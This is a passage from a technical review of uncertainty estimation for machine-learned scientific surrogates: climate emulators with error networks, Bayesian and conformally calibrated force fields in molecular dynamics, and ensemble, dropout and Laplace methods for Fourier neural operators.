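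For this model the team used a different check, an inverse network that tries to reconstruct the input from the emulator's output. A large mismatch suggests that the input lies outside the training data. With this check, the waves grew realistically over a simulated day, and stricter thresholds gave more accurate results. The check works only when the outputs determine the inputs, which rules out radiation, where about 50 outputs can't in general determine more than 200 inputs. The speed-up for this model also depends much more on the deferral fraction, because the original calculation is so slow. Sending even 1% of cases back to it would cut the speed-up from 100,000 to about 100.

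Krasnopolsky and colleagues ask why, if a second network can predict the emulator's errors, one wouldn't fix the emulator instead. They agree that this is possible in theory, but say that in practice the inputs that cause trouble are scattered through a space with around a thousand dimensions and are easier to flag than to study. They suggest improving the emulator gradually by having the model save the input and output each time it calls the original routine, then training the emulator on those cases. This would change the emulator's errors, so the error network would need retraining too.

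### Inputs unlike any in training

The error network can learn which conditions in its training data are hard for the emulator, but it can't learn this about other conditions because nobody has measured the emulator's error there. In those conditions, both networks extrapolate from the same inputs.

The networks Krasnopolsky describes add up terms of the form a · tanh(b + w · x), and tanh flattens out at 1 and −1. Far from the training data, the outputs of both the emulator and the error network therefore level off, while the original routine's answer may keep changing. Suppose the air gets warmer than anything in training, the predicted error levels off at 0.3 K/day, and the true heating rate rises by another 1 K/day for each further degree. After five more degrees, the emulator is wrong by about 5 K/day, but the predicted error is still 0.3 K/day, so the switch never calls the original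 routine.

*Machine-learned uncertainty quantification is not magic*, a study of radiation emulators that estimate their own uncertainty, calls the uncertainty that comes from unfamiliar inputs "fundamentally unresolvable". An error network can still help under some changes of conditions. *Effects of cloud microphysics on the universal performance* tested a radiation emulator trained with one cloud scheme on 14 others in a simulated line of storms. Errors in heating rates and radiation fluxes were 8.6% to 41.3% larger than with the original scheme, and a compound parameterization reduced them by 26.5% to 50.4%.

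*Beyond the Training Data* (Heuer, Beucler and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to represent storm clouds using data from one climate model, then installs it in another, ICON. The network also predicts its own error, which determines how its output is blended with that of ICON's conventional storm scheme. In one version, the network gets full weight when its predicted error is in the lowest 10% of those on validation data and no weight above the 60th percentile, with the weight falling linearly in between. If the predicted errors had the same distribution in ICON as on the validation data, the average weight would be 0.10 + ½ × 0.50 = 0.35. The actual average was 0.67, so the network tended to predict smaller errors in ICON than on the validation data, despite the change of climate model.

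The network predicted smaller errors in ICON, the unfamiliar model, than in the familiar one. ICON's columns may really have been easier, or the predictions may have been too low. Telling which is true would require the detailed storm simulations that supplied the training data, and ICON does not contain them. After seeing 20-year runs, Heuer and colleagues suggest that the network's confidence "may be overestimated".

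Those runs also weaken the evidence that blending improves the simulated climate. In a one-year run, the error in rainfall averaged by latitude was 0.387 mm/day for the blend, 0.491 for the conventional scheme and 0.600 for a network alone. But the team had picked this blend from many because it best matched the rainfall observations. Over 20 years, with retrained networks, the blend scored 0.380 and the conventional scheme 0.382. The conventional scheme is also a rougher approximation than the simulations the network learned from, so, unlike the fallback in a compound parameterization, it does not give the correct answer.

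Another option is to check only whether an input is unusual. *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection* (Sanford, Clark and colleagues, 2022) uses a network to correct the temperature, humidity and winds of a coarse climate model. With the correction always on, the simulation crashed after 38 days. The paper adds a novelty detector, a classifier that learns the region occupied by the training inputs and switches the correction off outside it. The best version ran for the full year, with the correction off in 50.7% of columns. Its temperature error was 1.53 K, compared with 2.09 K for the climate model without corrections. A cruder detector, which only checked that each input lay between its smallest and largest training values, also prevented the crash but had an error of 5.15 K.

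A novelty detector does not estimate the size of the error, so it may reject columns that the network would have handled well. Rejecting half of the columns was acceptable for Sanford and colleagues because switching the correction off takes no extra computing, but a radiation emulator would lose most of its speed-up if it rejected as many.

### Emulators since 2021

Song, Roh and Park (2021), in *Compound Parameterization to Improve the Accuracy of Radiation Emulator*, revived the 2008 design in a weather model for Korea. They compared an error network with a much simpler rule that estimates the emulator's uncertainty from the fraction of sky covered by cloud. Each did better in one of two modes of use, and the cloud rule gave the lowest error overall. Returning to the original routine took considerable extra time, so they calculated radiation less often to keep the speed-up at 60 times.

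Other emulators stayed stable with no error check. In *Robustness of Neural Network Emulations of Radiative Transfer Parameterizations*, Belochitski and Krasnopolsky (2021) put radiation emulators that were about ten years old into a much newer weather model. The emulators had trained on carbon dioxide levels of 350 to 380 parts per million, and the new level was about 409, yet two seven-month runs were stable and realistic. The emulators failed with the new model's cloud scheme, giving unphysical values for the heat escaping to space, so the experiments used the older scheme. In a companion study, *Stable Emulation of an Entire Suite of Model Physics*, Belochitski and Krasnopolsky (2021) replaced all the physics routines with one network, which was stable in 24 ten-day forecasts, a year-long run and a run at four times the training resolution.

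Recent work on long runs has mostly sought stability through training rather than a switch. Heuer and colleagues' simulations became unstable after 1.5 to 3 years even with error-guided blending, and they reached 20 years only after adding random noise to the inputs during training. Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, ran ICON for a simulated decade with a network for cloud processes. They credit physical constraints and repeated testing inside the full model, and they warn that high accuracy on stored data is not enough. That warning applies to the aerosol emulator in Ahmed, Qadeer and colleagues (2026), *Assessing Emulator Design and Training for Modal Aerosol Microphysics Parameterizations in E3SMv2*, which has so far been tested only on stored data from one season.

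*Probabilistic Emulation of the Community Radiative Transfer Model Using Machine Learning* (2025) presents a network that predicts both what a weather satellite would measure and its own likely error. The network is about ten times faster than the original code, but the paper still proposes a threshold, so that the network is used only where its predicted error is low. The error predictions are less reliable for large, rare errors, but larger predicted errors still go with larger actual ones, which is nearly all a threshold requires.

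A switch of this kind works column by column, but some newer emulators don't compute columns separately. *CAMulator* (Chapman, Schreck and colleagues, 2025) replaces all of a later version of the Community Atmosphere Model with one network that steps the global atmosphere forward. It conserves air mass, moisture and energy by design and stays stable in indefinitely long runs, although its climate varies slightly less than the original's. To correct a single doubtful column, the user would have to run the original model for the entire globe.

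## Molecular dynamics with Bayesian force fields

Molecular dynamics simulations share CAMulator's limitation on a much smaller scale. The reference solver's quantum calculation covers every atom in the simulated cell together, so a doubtful prediction for one atom means recalculating all of them. Each return to the solver is therefore slow, which is a good reason to learn something from the result.

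### Atoms, quantum forces and force fields

Molecular dynamics follows a group of atoms by calculating the force on each one, moving every atom a tiny distance according to Newton's laws, and repeating. A step usually covers about a femtosecond, so simulating one nanosecond takes about a million steps. The forces depend on the electrons, and the usual way to calculate the forces is density functional theory (DFT), which finds a material's energy from its electron density. DFT is the reference solver here, and its computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons. Even for a few dozen atoms, one calculation can take a minute on a 32-core machine, and at that rate a million steps would take nearly two years.

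A learned force field replaces DFT with a fitted function. It takes the positions of the atoms, adds up an energy contribution from each atom's surroundings, and computes the forces from how the total energy changes as the atoms move. The same positions always give the same forces, so this surrogate is deterministic. It runs in closed loop, since the forces it predicts determine the next positions it receives. Different versions of DFT approximate the interaction between electrons differently and give somewhat different forces. The surrogate error is normally the difference from whichever version supplied the training data.

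### Calling DFT when a force is uncertain

FLARE is a force field that Vandermause, Torrisi and colleagues (2019) introduced in *On-the-Fly Active Learning of Interpretable Bayesian Force Fields for Atomistic Rare Events*. It uses a Gaussian process, which predicts a value at a new input by comparing that input with every training input. A function called a kernel measures how similar two inputs are, and so how much each training value should count. The same comparison gives an uncertainty. With one training example and no noise, the variance of the prediction is

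σ² = s²(1 − ρ²)

where s is the uncertainty before any data and ρ is the similarity between the new input and the training example, from 0 to 1. A new input identical to the example has no uncertainty, and one with nothing in common with it has σ = s. However strange the input, σ cannot exceed s. The training forces do not appear in the formula at all, so σ measures how unfamiliar an input is, and does not directly measure how wrong earlier predictions were. The forces have only an indirect effect, because FLARE chooses s and the other kernel settings to fit them.

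FLARE's kernel compares pairs and triplets of neighbouring atoms. It leaves out distant atoms and any effect that depends on four or more atoms at once, so no amount of data would make the force field match DFT exactly. The Gaussian process accounts for the remaining mismatch with a single noise value, σₙ, which it fits to the training data. DFT gives the same forces every time, so σₙ is mostly an estimate of misspecification, averaged over the training data.

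A run starts with one DFT calculation, which supplies the first training forces. At each step the Gaussian process predicts the three force components on every atom and a σ for each component. If every σ is below a threshold, set by Vandermause and colleagues at either σₙ or 2σₙ, the program moves the atoms using the predicted forces. If any σ is above it, the program runs DFT on the whole cell, adds the forces on the most uncertain atoms to the training set, and refits the kernel settings and σₙ. Krasnopolsky and colleagues had suggested retraining on such cases later, but FLARE retrains immediately, so the force field, its error estimate and the threshold all change during the run.

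Vandermause and colleagues explain that an earlier on-the-fly method by Li, Kermode and De Vita could not rely on such a switch because the internal error estimate of its Gaussian process did not correlate with the true error. The method had to run DFT to measure its error.

Vandermause and colleagues tested their estimate by training on a 32-atom aluminium crystal with atoms displaced at random by up to 5% of the crystal spacing, then predicting the forces in crystals with displacements of 1% to 50%. Beyond 5%, the average σ rose above σₙ, so a threshold at σₙ would typically have triggered a DFT calculation. Beyond 20%, σ came close to its ceiling while the errors kept growing, so it could still trigger DFT but greatly underestimated the errors. At 50%, the largest force component was 200.5 eV/Å (electronvolts per ångström), compared with 1.48 in the training crystal.

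### Calls made and time saved

In one test, Vandermause and colleagues simulated 32 aluminium atoms for 10 picoseconds and melted the crystal halfway through. FLARE called DFT often at the start and far less often after about 30 steps. The calls became frequent again just after the melt, when the atoms entered arrangements unlike any in the solid. The whole run needed fewer than 100 calls. The fitted noise also rose sharply on melting, because the liquid is harder to model, and the threshold for calling DFT rose with it. FLARE therefore accepted larger errors in the liquid than in the solid, which kept the number of calls about the same for both.

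A longer run simulated one nanosecond of a crystal with one atom missing. Neighbouring atoms hop into the gap only every few hundred picoseconds, so short simulations miss the event. FLARE made no DFT calls after the first 400 picoseconds. The run took 68.8 hours. Calling DFT at every step would have taken more than two years, over 300 times as long. As a check, the team calculated DFT forces along the path of a hop, and these were within one standard deviation of the predictions.

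The number of calls also depends on the settings. For silver iodide, whose silver ions move almost like a liquid, the team set the threshold at 2σₙ and added the forces on ten atoms to the training set after each call. A 15-picosecond run needed 39 calls. The looser threshold contributed to a delay of about a picosecond between a rise in temperature and the next call. Across five other materials, the number of calls ranged from 16 to 237. Later checks against DFT found typical force errors of about 0.1 eV/Å, except for carbon, which was much hotter and had an error of 0.42 eV/Å.

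The trained silver iodide force field, with its Gaussian process converted into a fast lookup table, was used to simulate 10,976 atoms for a nanosecond. The silver ions began to move freely between 400 and 450 K, and the measured transition temperature is 420 K. Switching back to DFT would be impractical at this size. If DFT's computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons, one calculation on 10,976 atoms would take about 12 million times as long as on the 48-atom training cell. FLARE's error estimate can therefore trigger DFT calculations while the force field is learning, but in large simulations it can only flag steps with high estimated error.

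Johansson, Lim and colleagues (2022) used the estimate in both ways in *Micron-scale heterogeneous catalysis with Bayesian force fields from first principles*. They trained a later version of FLARE on hydrogen reacting at a platinum surface, using 575 DFT calls and 568.8 node hours. They estimate that running DFT at every step of the same trajectories would have taken 138.7 years on one node, about 2,100 times as much computing time. Simulations of hydrogen alone or platinum alone needed only 36 of the calls. The other 539 came from the two runs that combined them, where the reactions happen.

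In a simulation of half a million atoms with an early version of this force field, the uncertainty spiked. Platinum atoms were leaving the surface and hydrogen atoms were clumping together, neither of which should happen. The small training cells had not sampled atoms that close together or that far apart, so the team trained the model again on denser and hotter hydrogen and on melting platinum. In a later run of a million atoms, the largest uncertainty stayed below the threshold for 320 picoseconds. This shows that the atoms stayed in arrangements similar to those in the training data, but not that the forces were right. To save time, this version also calculates the uncertainty with a simpler kernel than the one it uses for the forces. Separate evidence supports the forces, including average errors of 91 meV/Å on platinum and 74 meV/Å on hydrogen, and an activation energy of 0.25 eV for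 the reaction, compared with 0.23 eV in experiments.

Training sometimes needs more calls than this. Owen, Naghdi and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Atomistic Predictions of Crystal Dislocation Dynamics using Bayesian Force Fields*, made 11,408 DFT calls over 521 nanoseconds of simulated copper. For most of that time, FLARE made about one call per 50 picoseconds. In the runs that let the simulated cell shear freely, which totaled only 0.14 nanoseconds, it made about one call every 0.09 picoseconds. The fraction of steps sent to DFT thus varied by a factor of several hundred for the same metal, depending on the simulated conditions.

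### Error bars that shrink too far

As data accumulate, σ falls and FLARE stops calling DFT. This is sensible for choosing training data, since another similar calculation would barely change the fit. However, the forces FLARE accepts are still wrong by about σₙ, and σ alone does not reflect this error.

The flat line at height 1/3 that best fits y = x² between −1 and 1 shows how large the gap between stated uncertainty and actual error can be. The average of (x² − 1/3)² is 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45, so the line's typical error is √(4/45) ≈ 0.30. Standard regression treats these errors as independent random noise. With 10,000 evenly spread points, averaging shrinks the effect of such noise by √10,000 = 100, so the formula gives an uncertainty of 0.003 for the intercept. But the errors follow a fixed pattern, with the line too high in the middle and too low near the ends, and adding points does not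 reduce them.

At x = 0 the line is wrong by 0.33, over 100 times its stated uncertainty. The 95% band contains the curve only very close to the two points where the line crosses it, x = ±0.58, which is about 1.4% of the interval.

Adding the fitted noise back, as FLARE does when it reports a total uncertainty √(σ² + σₙ²), widens the band to about ±0.58 everywhere. The band then looks well calibrated on average, since it contains the curve for 96% of inputs, but it is as wide where the line is exact as where the error is largest. The inputs it misses all lie within about 0.04 of the two ends. The constant uncertainty in the office example has the same weakness.

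Swinburne and Perez argue that the noise term should not absorb the misfit. They treat the noise as a property of the solver, with a standard deviation ε that is close to zero for a well-converged quantum calculation. They judge a fit by its generalization error, the average of −log p, where p is the probability density the fitted model gives to the true answer. Confident wrong predictions increase this error sharply. Given enough data, Bayesian regression leaves a single line with a spread of ε around it. The misfit then contributes (4/45)/(2ε²) to the generalization error, which is 4.4 for ε = 0.1, 444 for ε = 0.01 and 44,444 for ε = 0.001. This term grows as 1/ε², so the generalization error diverges as the solver becomes deterministic.

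Bayesian regression settles on the flat line at 1/3 because it minimizes the expected loss rather than the generalization error. The expected loss scores each parameter setting separately and then averages the scores, so giving weight to any line other than the flat one, which scores best, makes the average worse. The generalization error pools the predictions of all the lines before taking the logarithm. A line that passes through the true value at x = 0 then improves the score there even if it is poor elsewhere, so a varied collection of lines can beat the best single one. The expected loss is never smaller than the generalization error. Minimizing the expected loss does no harm in this limit if the model can match the solver exactly, but it makes a misspecified model confident in a wrong answer.

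### Fitting every training point exactly, one at a time

Swinburne and Perez show that, to avoid the divergence, the distribution over parameters must give some weight to at least one exact fit for each training point. They call the parameter settings that reproduce a given point its pointwise optimal parameter set, or POPS. For example, no straight line passes through every point of a parabola, but many lines pass through each point, and the distribution must include at least one of them.

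Many distributions satisfy this condition, including very wide ones, so the method looks for a compact one. For each training point it takes the exact fit that has the smallest error on all the data. In a linear model this needs no new optimization. For the parabola, the chosen line through the point at x₀ has

intercept = 1/3 + r/h and slope = 3x₀r/h

where r = x₀² − 1/3 is the error of the original line there (truth minus line) and h = 1 + 3x₀² is the leverage, which measures how strongly a point at that position pulls on the fit. For x₀ = 0 the result is a flat line at height zero. For x₀ = 1 it is the line 0.5 + 0.5x, which passes through the curve at (1, 1).

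Over all the training points, the intercepts run from 0 to 0.5 and the slopes from −0.5 to 0.5. Swinburne and Perez take the smallest box that contains them and draw parameters uniformly from it. The resulting lines span −0.5|x| to 0.5 + 0.5|x| at each x, a range that contains x² everywhere on the interval. A million training points would give the same range. It is also wide, running from about −0.29 to 0.79 at x = 0.58, where the original line is exactly right.

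One test of the box on real atomic data used a tungsten force field with 1,596 parameters and training data from 10,000 small groups of atoms. On 10,000 held-out energies and force components, the true value fell outside the box's range in 2% of cases when training points were scarce (0.06 per parameter) and 0.2% when they were plentiful (33 per parameter). The box also predicted the average error fairly well, overstating it by 23%, so it did not capture the true values simply by giving a very wide range. The whole analysis took about 20 minutes on one processor core.

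A model of a four-metal alloy, with 120 parameters and 43,250 training forces, gave similar results, except that the box slightly underestimated how common the largest errors were. The box's range was wider for forces with larger errors, so it ranked the errors as well as bounding them. Results were also good for the energies of about 50,000 small organic molecules. However, all these models were linear, and the formula for the exact fits applies only to linear models. The condition concerns training points, so it gives no guarantee for arrangements of atoms unlike those in the training data.

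### Rescaling against held-out calculations

The box takes its width from the training errors, with no check on how often it is right. Recent work instead multiplies an existing uncertainty by a factor chosen on held-out DFT calculations. The simplest version, conformal prediction with a single factor, corrects the average size of the uncertainty estimates but cannot change which atoms have the largest ones.

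In *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, Ho, Ortner and Wang (2025) calibrated a Bayesian-style uncertainty based on the last layer of MACE-MP-0, a neural force field trained on a broad database of materials. On lithium chloride, the rank correlation between this uncertainty and the true force error was 0.386 both before and after conformal scaling. Using a separate scaling factor for each of four kinds of atomic surroundings raised it to 0.420.

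Ho and colleagues' own method lets the scaling factor vary smoothly. A small network predicts each atom's factor from a description of its surroundings, and is trained to make the scaled uncertainty match the actual force error. This raised the correlation to 0.589, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives up the coverage guarantee of conformal prediction. It is in effect an error network like the one Krasnopolsky's team used for radiation, with the Bayesian uncertainty as a starting point. It also needs little data because every configuration contains many atoms, and the results stopped improving after about 25 configurations.

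The method still worked on some unfamiliar inputs. Calibrating on catalyst surfaces without platinum raised the correlation from 0.347 to 0.677 on surfaces that contained platinum. Another test ran DFT every 4 picoseconds along a simulation and checked whether the uncertainty identified the configuration with the largest error in each stretch. In 12-picosecond stretches, which hold about three configurations, the original uncertainty was right 30% of the time and the recalibrated one 70%. In 20-picosecond stretches, they were right 0% and 50% of the time. Picking at random would succeed about a third and a fifth of the time, so the original uncertainty was no better than chance. These percentages come from only a few stretches, perhaps ten or fewer.

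One remaining practical obstacle to switching is the time needed to compute the uncertainty. In the lithium chloride test, the last-layer uncertainty took about 50 times as long to compute as the forces, while the learned factor that multiplies it added almost no time.

*Jackknife-conformal uncertainty for linear ACE potentials* (Kermode, 2026) keeps the single conformal factor but changes the uncertainty it multiplies. The new uncertainty is based on the jackknife, which measures how far the fitted parameters move when one training configuration is left out. The combined shifts show which predictions depend heavily on configurations that the model fits badly. A closed formula gives every shift from a single fit. The study uses two linear force fields for silicon, with 223 and 5,476 parameters.

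POPS and the jackknife both use a training point's error and its leverage h, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. POPS divides the error by h to find how far the fit must move to reproduce the point, while the jackknife divides it by 1 − h to find how far the fit moves when the point is left out. The jackknife's uncertainty therefore shrinks as data accumulate, as the Bayesian one does. For the straight line with 10,000 points, it is 0.003 at the centre and 0.007 at the ends. The jackknife's band must be widened by a factor of about 106 to contain the curve for 90% of inputs, and the inputs where it still fails all lie within 0.1 of the centre.

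Kermode measured what fraction of the true forces in silicon fell inside a region meant to contain 90% of them. The last two columns come from force fields refitted without any cracks or screw dislocations (line defects in the crystal), then tested on them.

| Method | Test data, smaller model | Test data, larger model | Cracks and dislocations, smaller model | Cracks and dislocations, larger model |
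|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackknife with one conformal factor | 87% | 90% | 86% | 93% |
| Bayesian posterior with one fitted factor | 72% | 60% | 58% | 46% |
| POPS box | 95% | 84% | 89% | 59% |

The Bayesian posterior covers too little even though its factor was set on the same test data used to score it. Part of the gap may arise because Kermode set that factor using energies, forces and stresses together, at the 68% level. But coverage that varies this much suggests that the posterior's width doesn't match the errors well. With the jackknife, the smaller model covers too little because of the rule used to carry the factor over from a fit on 80% of the data to a fit on all of it. Kermode kept the rule because changing it after seeing the test results would have meant tuning on them.

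The jackknife's coverage is also uneven, which its averages don't show. For the larger model, the regions contained the true force for 78% of atoms in cells with a missing atom and for all atoms in one dense crystal form. When the calibration factor gave equal weight to each configuration instead of each atom, the regions covered only 82% and 84% of atoms, because the many small, easily predicted cells dominated the calibration.

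Kermode also tried a factor that varies with each atom's surroundings, similar to the one from Ho and colleagues. It evened out coverage on familiar kinds of silicon but lowered the larger model's coverage on cracks and dislocations from 93% to 87%. Kermode explains that atoms near these defects can have larger errors, but the model gives them narrow regions because they resemble atoms in the ordinary crystal. The two studies do not contradict each other, because Ho and colleagues tested ranking and Kermode tested size.

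The POPS box was sensitive to the choice of training values and to the penalty on large parameters. When Kermode built it from every training value, as the theory requires, some of its force fields gave energies for the ordinary crystal that differed by 2 × 10¹² meV per atom. A few values had almost no leverage, so dividing by it produced enormous corrections. The standard software avoids this by using only the half of the values with the highest leverage, but this gives up the guarantee of an exact fit for every training value. Even then, the spread in crystal energy for the smaller model changed by a factor of about 60 with the strength of the penalty.

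### From forces to material properties

People usually run these simulations to find material properties, such as stiffness or the energy needed to remove an atom. Combining separate error bands for each force or energy gives poor error estimates for these properties, because errors in similar structures largely cancel. For example, if a force field's energies for a perfect crystal and for the same crystal with one atom missing each have an uncertainty of 0.5 eV, and the two errors have a correlation of 0.98, the uncertainty of the difference is 0.5 × √(2 × 0.02) = 0.1 eV. Treating the errors as independent would give 0.71 eV. Swinburne and Perez make this argument for uncertainty in the parameters. Each draw from the parameter distribution is a complete force field, so running the whole calculation with many draws preserves the correlations between errors.

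Kermode tried this on 20 properties of silicon for which DFT values exist, with a factor fitted only to forces. About 19 should have fallen inside their 95% intervals. The jackknife intervals contained 17 for the smaller model and 15 for the larger one, the POPS intervals 15 and 17, and the Bayesian posterior intervals 15 and 12. Without the fitted factor, the jackknife intervals contained 8 and 5. Differences of two or three mean little because there are only 20 properties and their errors are correlated. The larger model's intervals were typically about a quarter as wide as the smaller model's, so they did reflect the quality of the models.

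Both models failed on the energy needed to squeeze an extra atom into the crystal. For three positions of the extra atom, the larger model's energies were too low by 0.37 to 0.60 eV, and the DFT values lay outside all three intervals. Every training example with an extra atom was a snapshot of a hot, vibrating crystal, but this energy is defined for a crystal at rest. The jackknife cannot detect a bias shared by all the snapshots, because leaving one out barely changes the fit.

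Kermode found a clue to the failures in the training data by plotting each model's errors on the hot snapshots against the strength of the vibration and extending the trend to zero. The extrapolated error was 0.38 eV for the larger model, close to its errors at two of the three positions, and 1.58 eV for the smaller one, whose errors ranged from 1.18 to 1.74 eV. Adding this error to the uncertainty brought coverage close to the stated level. Kermode devised the correction after seeing the failures, so it is more an explanation of them than an independent test.

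Fisher, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation*, calibrate a list of energies or forces together. Their score measures the error in the whole list, allowing for the correlations that a Gaussian process predicts between its values. This gives an ellipsoid that should contain all the true values with a chosen probability. If a property is a fixed weighted sum of those values, projecting the ellipsoid gives a range for the property. This range contains the true property whenever the ellipsoid contains the true values, so coverage does not fall. But the range can also contain the true property when the ellipsoid does not contain the true values, so it is often wider than necessary.

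For the energy of removing an atom from silicon, the ranges from every method that Fisher and colleagues tried contained the DFT value more often than their stated coverage level. A version calibrated for that property gave the narrowest ranges. Widening the bands for the two energies involved separately, until both had adequate coverage, gave ranges up to 2.3 times as wide.

The stiffness calculations had further problems. One way to calculate stiffness needs the energies of 24 slightly strained versions of a single crystal. To save computing, the team calibrated on random groups of 24 unrelated silicon structures. Conformal guarantees require calibration and test cases to be interchangeable, and these are not, because errors in versions of one crystal are much more alike than errors in unrelated structures. In synthetic tests, a mismatch of this kind made coverage too high.

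Other steps tend to lower coverage. The force field first relaxes the strained atoms to their lowest-energy positions, so its errors affect which structures it then evaluates. DFT relaxes the atoms separately and reaches slightly different structures. The weighted sum also only approximates the true stiffness, and the calibration accounts for neither difference. In the main experiments, these effects roughly offset the ones that raise coverage, and the ellipsoids met their stated level. With a larger silicon cell or smaller strains, coverage was too low at some or all of the levels that Fisher and colleagues tested.

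## Fourier neural operators with ensembles, dropout and Laplace approximations

The linear force fields in Kermode's study have at most 5,476 parameters, and an exact formula gives the change in the fit when any one training configuration is removed. A neural operator can have more than a million weights, and no such formula exists for it. Researchers estimate its uncertainty by training it several times, randomly perturbing it, or approximating the distribution of its weights. Each method measures how much the predictions vary, so it is less useful when much of the error is the same in every prediction.

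### The Fourier neural operator

Darcy flow, the earlier example of predicting water pressure in a block of rock from its permeability, is a standard test problem for neural operators. In *Structure-Aware Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Operator PDE Surrogates*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a Fourier neural operator (FNO) for this problem on 1,000 solver runs. The FNO had 1,196,801 weights and worked on an 85 × 85 grid.

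An FNO first uses a small lifting network to turn the input at each grid point into a list of numbers, or channels. It then applies several Fourier layers, each of which computes

v_new(x) = g( W v(x) + F⁻¹[R · F v](x) )

Here v(x) is the list of channel values at point x. The Fourier transform F rewrites each channel as a sum of waves. The layer multiplies the coefficients of the longest waves by learned matrices R, one per wavelength, discards the shorter waves, and transforms the result back with F⁻¹. The learned matrix W acts on each point separately, and g is a fixed nonlinear function. After the last layer, a small projection network turns the channels into the solution.

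Every wave spans the whole domain, so a single layer lets the permeability in one corner affect the predicted pressure everywhere. The matrices R correspond to wavelengths rather than grid points, so the same network can run on coarser or finer grids.

### Three ways to get a spread

A deep ensemble consists of M networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights and a different order of training examples. The prediction is their average s̄(x), and the error estimate is their standard deviation:

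σ²(x) = (1/(M − 1)) Σₘ (sₘ(x) − s̄(x))²

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. In each run, it multiplies each chosen unit by 0 with probability p and by 1/(1 − p) otherwise, which leaves the unit's average unchanged. The formula for σ² is the same, with S random runs in place of M networks. Tangsali and colleagues used concrete dropout, which learns a separate p for each layer.

The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. In Bayesian terms, the training loss L(w), suitably scaled, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the weights w given the data. At the trained weights w\* the loss is at a minimum, so its slope is zero, and nearby

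L(w) ≈ L(w\*) + ½ (w − w\*)ᵀ H (w − w\*)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, or curvature. The weights therefore have roughly a Gaussian distribution with mean w\* and covariance Σ = H⁻¹. Where the loss rises steeply, the data fix the weights tightly and the variance is small. To turn this into an uncertainty about the output, the linearized version treats the output as a straight-line function of the weights near w\*. If J(x) is the derivative of the output at x with respect to the weights, then

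σ²(x) = J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ

For a million weights, H has a trillion entries, so researchers restrict it to the last layer or approximate it with a much smaller matrix.

*Linearization Turns Neural Operators into Function-Valued Gaussian Processes* (Magnani, Pförtner and colleagues, 2024) extends this to neural operators. Replacing the second J(x) with J(x′) gives the covariance between the errors at two points, so the result is a Gaussian process whose random draws are whole solution fields. The FNO version varies only the weights of the last Fourier layer, and a single full run of the network is enough to compute the mean and variance at any point.

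The table compares the methods' requirements. The times are for Song and colleagues' Darcy problem on one graphics card.

| Method | Training | Use, per input | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 10 | 10 networks | 10 runs | More than 100 minutes of training |
| Dropout, 20 runs | 1 network | 20 runs | About 10 minutes of training, 1 minute of predictions |
| Laplace | 1 network, plus the curvature | 1 run, plus derivatives | About 10 minutes of training, 1 minute for the curvature |

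Estimates of σ from few samples are noisy. For S independent Gaussian samples, the relative error of σ is about 1/√(2(S − 1)), which is 35% for five networks and 16% for twenty dropout runs. On one airfoil flow, Tangsali and colleagues found that raising the number of dropout runs from 5 to 40 increased the rank correlation between σ and the error from 0.57 to 0.66.

None of these methods guarantees coverage, as *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* (2025) points out for dropout and ensembles. Some uses still depend on the size of σ. *Neural Network Surrogates with Uncertainty Quantification for Inverse Problems* (Jimenez-Beltran, Vergari and colleagues, 2026) uses a surrogate to infer unknown parameters from noisy measurements. It adds the surrogate's last-layer Laplace variance to the measurement noise variance, so the measurements count for less where the surrogate is uncertain. If σ is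 too small, the inferred parameters look more certain than they are.

### The error that all members share

Let b(x) be the average error of all the networks that a training procedure could produce, and let dₘ(x) be the amount by which member m departs from that average. Then

sₘ(x) = f(x) + b(x) + dₘ(x)

Subtracting one member from another cancels both the true answer f and the shared error b. The spread therefore estimates only v(x), the variance of dₘ, however many members there are. The expected squared error of the ensemble average is b² + v/M. Averaging improves the prediction only by reducing the part of the error that the spread measures, and it leaves b unchanged.

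This gives a rough check on how much of an ensemble's error its members share. If five members had no shared error and their individual errors were Gaussian, the root-mean-square pull would be √(2/5), or about 0.63. Tangsali and colleagues measured 3.05 for five networks on car bodies of the type used in training, so most of the error was common to all five.

Ensemble members share errors because they share a design, a training set and a loss function. If the design smooths out sharp fronts, every member will blur them in the same places. These shared errors include the misspecification that Bayesian force fields leave out. *Position* (2025) fitted a deep ensemble to synthetic data with almost no noise, and the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low in a region where its predictions were clearly wrong. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*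 (2026) found that ensemble members barely disagreed on any of the datasets it studied. The paper attributes this to the way graph networks pass information between neighbouring points, which makes predictions at those points similar in every member.

Researchers also disagree about what the remaining spread means. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) split the variation between retrained networks into a part due to the choice of training data and a part due to randomness in training. The second part, which ensembles capture, appeared to be larger. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that the spread does not measure epistemic uncertainty. When the training objective determines the predictions, the members agree even where the data leave the answer open. Otherwise, the spread reflects the random starting weights, and its scale depends on an optimizer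 setting. These findings are compatible because the earlier paper measures shares of the variation, while the later one concerns whether the variation has the right size. Neither kind of variation includes b.

Dropout and the Laplace approximation vary the weights around one trained network, so they can miss errors specific to that training run, which an ensemble would reveal.

Magnani and colleagues identify a further problem with ensembles when the error estimate must cover the whole field. The deviations of ten members from their mean span at most nine directions, while a field on an 85 × 85 grid has 7,225 values. The ensemble therefore gives zero variance to any part of the error outside those directions, even if σ looks reasonable at every point. A linearized Laplace approximation can in principle vary in as many directions as it has weights.

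### Outside the training range

Mouli, Maddix and colleagues (2024), in *Using Uncertainty Quantification to Characterize and Improve Out-of-Domain Learning for PDEs*, showed the advantage of ensembles under distribution shift. They trained FNOs on 400 solutions of the heat equation with diffusivities between 1 and 5, then tested them at diffusivities between 7 and 8. Dropout, a last-layer Laplace approximation and a network that predicts its own variance all gave narrow uncertainty bands that missed the true solution, while the bands from an ensemble of ten contained it.

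Their main score is n-MeRCI, which measures how well σ follows the error:

n-MeRCI = (mean of τσ − mean |e|) / (max |e| − mean |e|)

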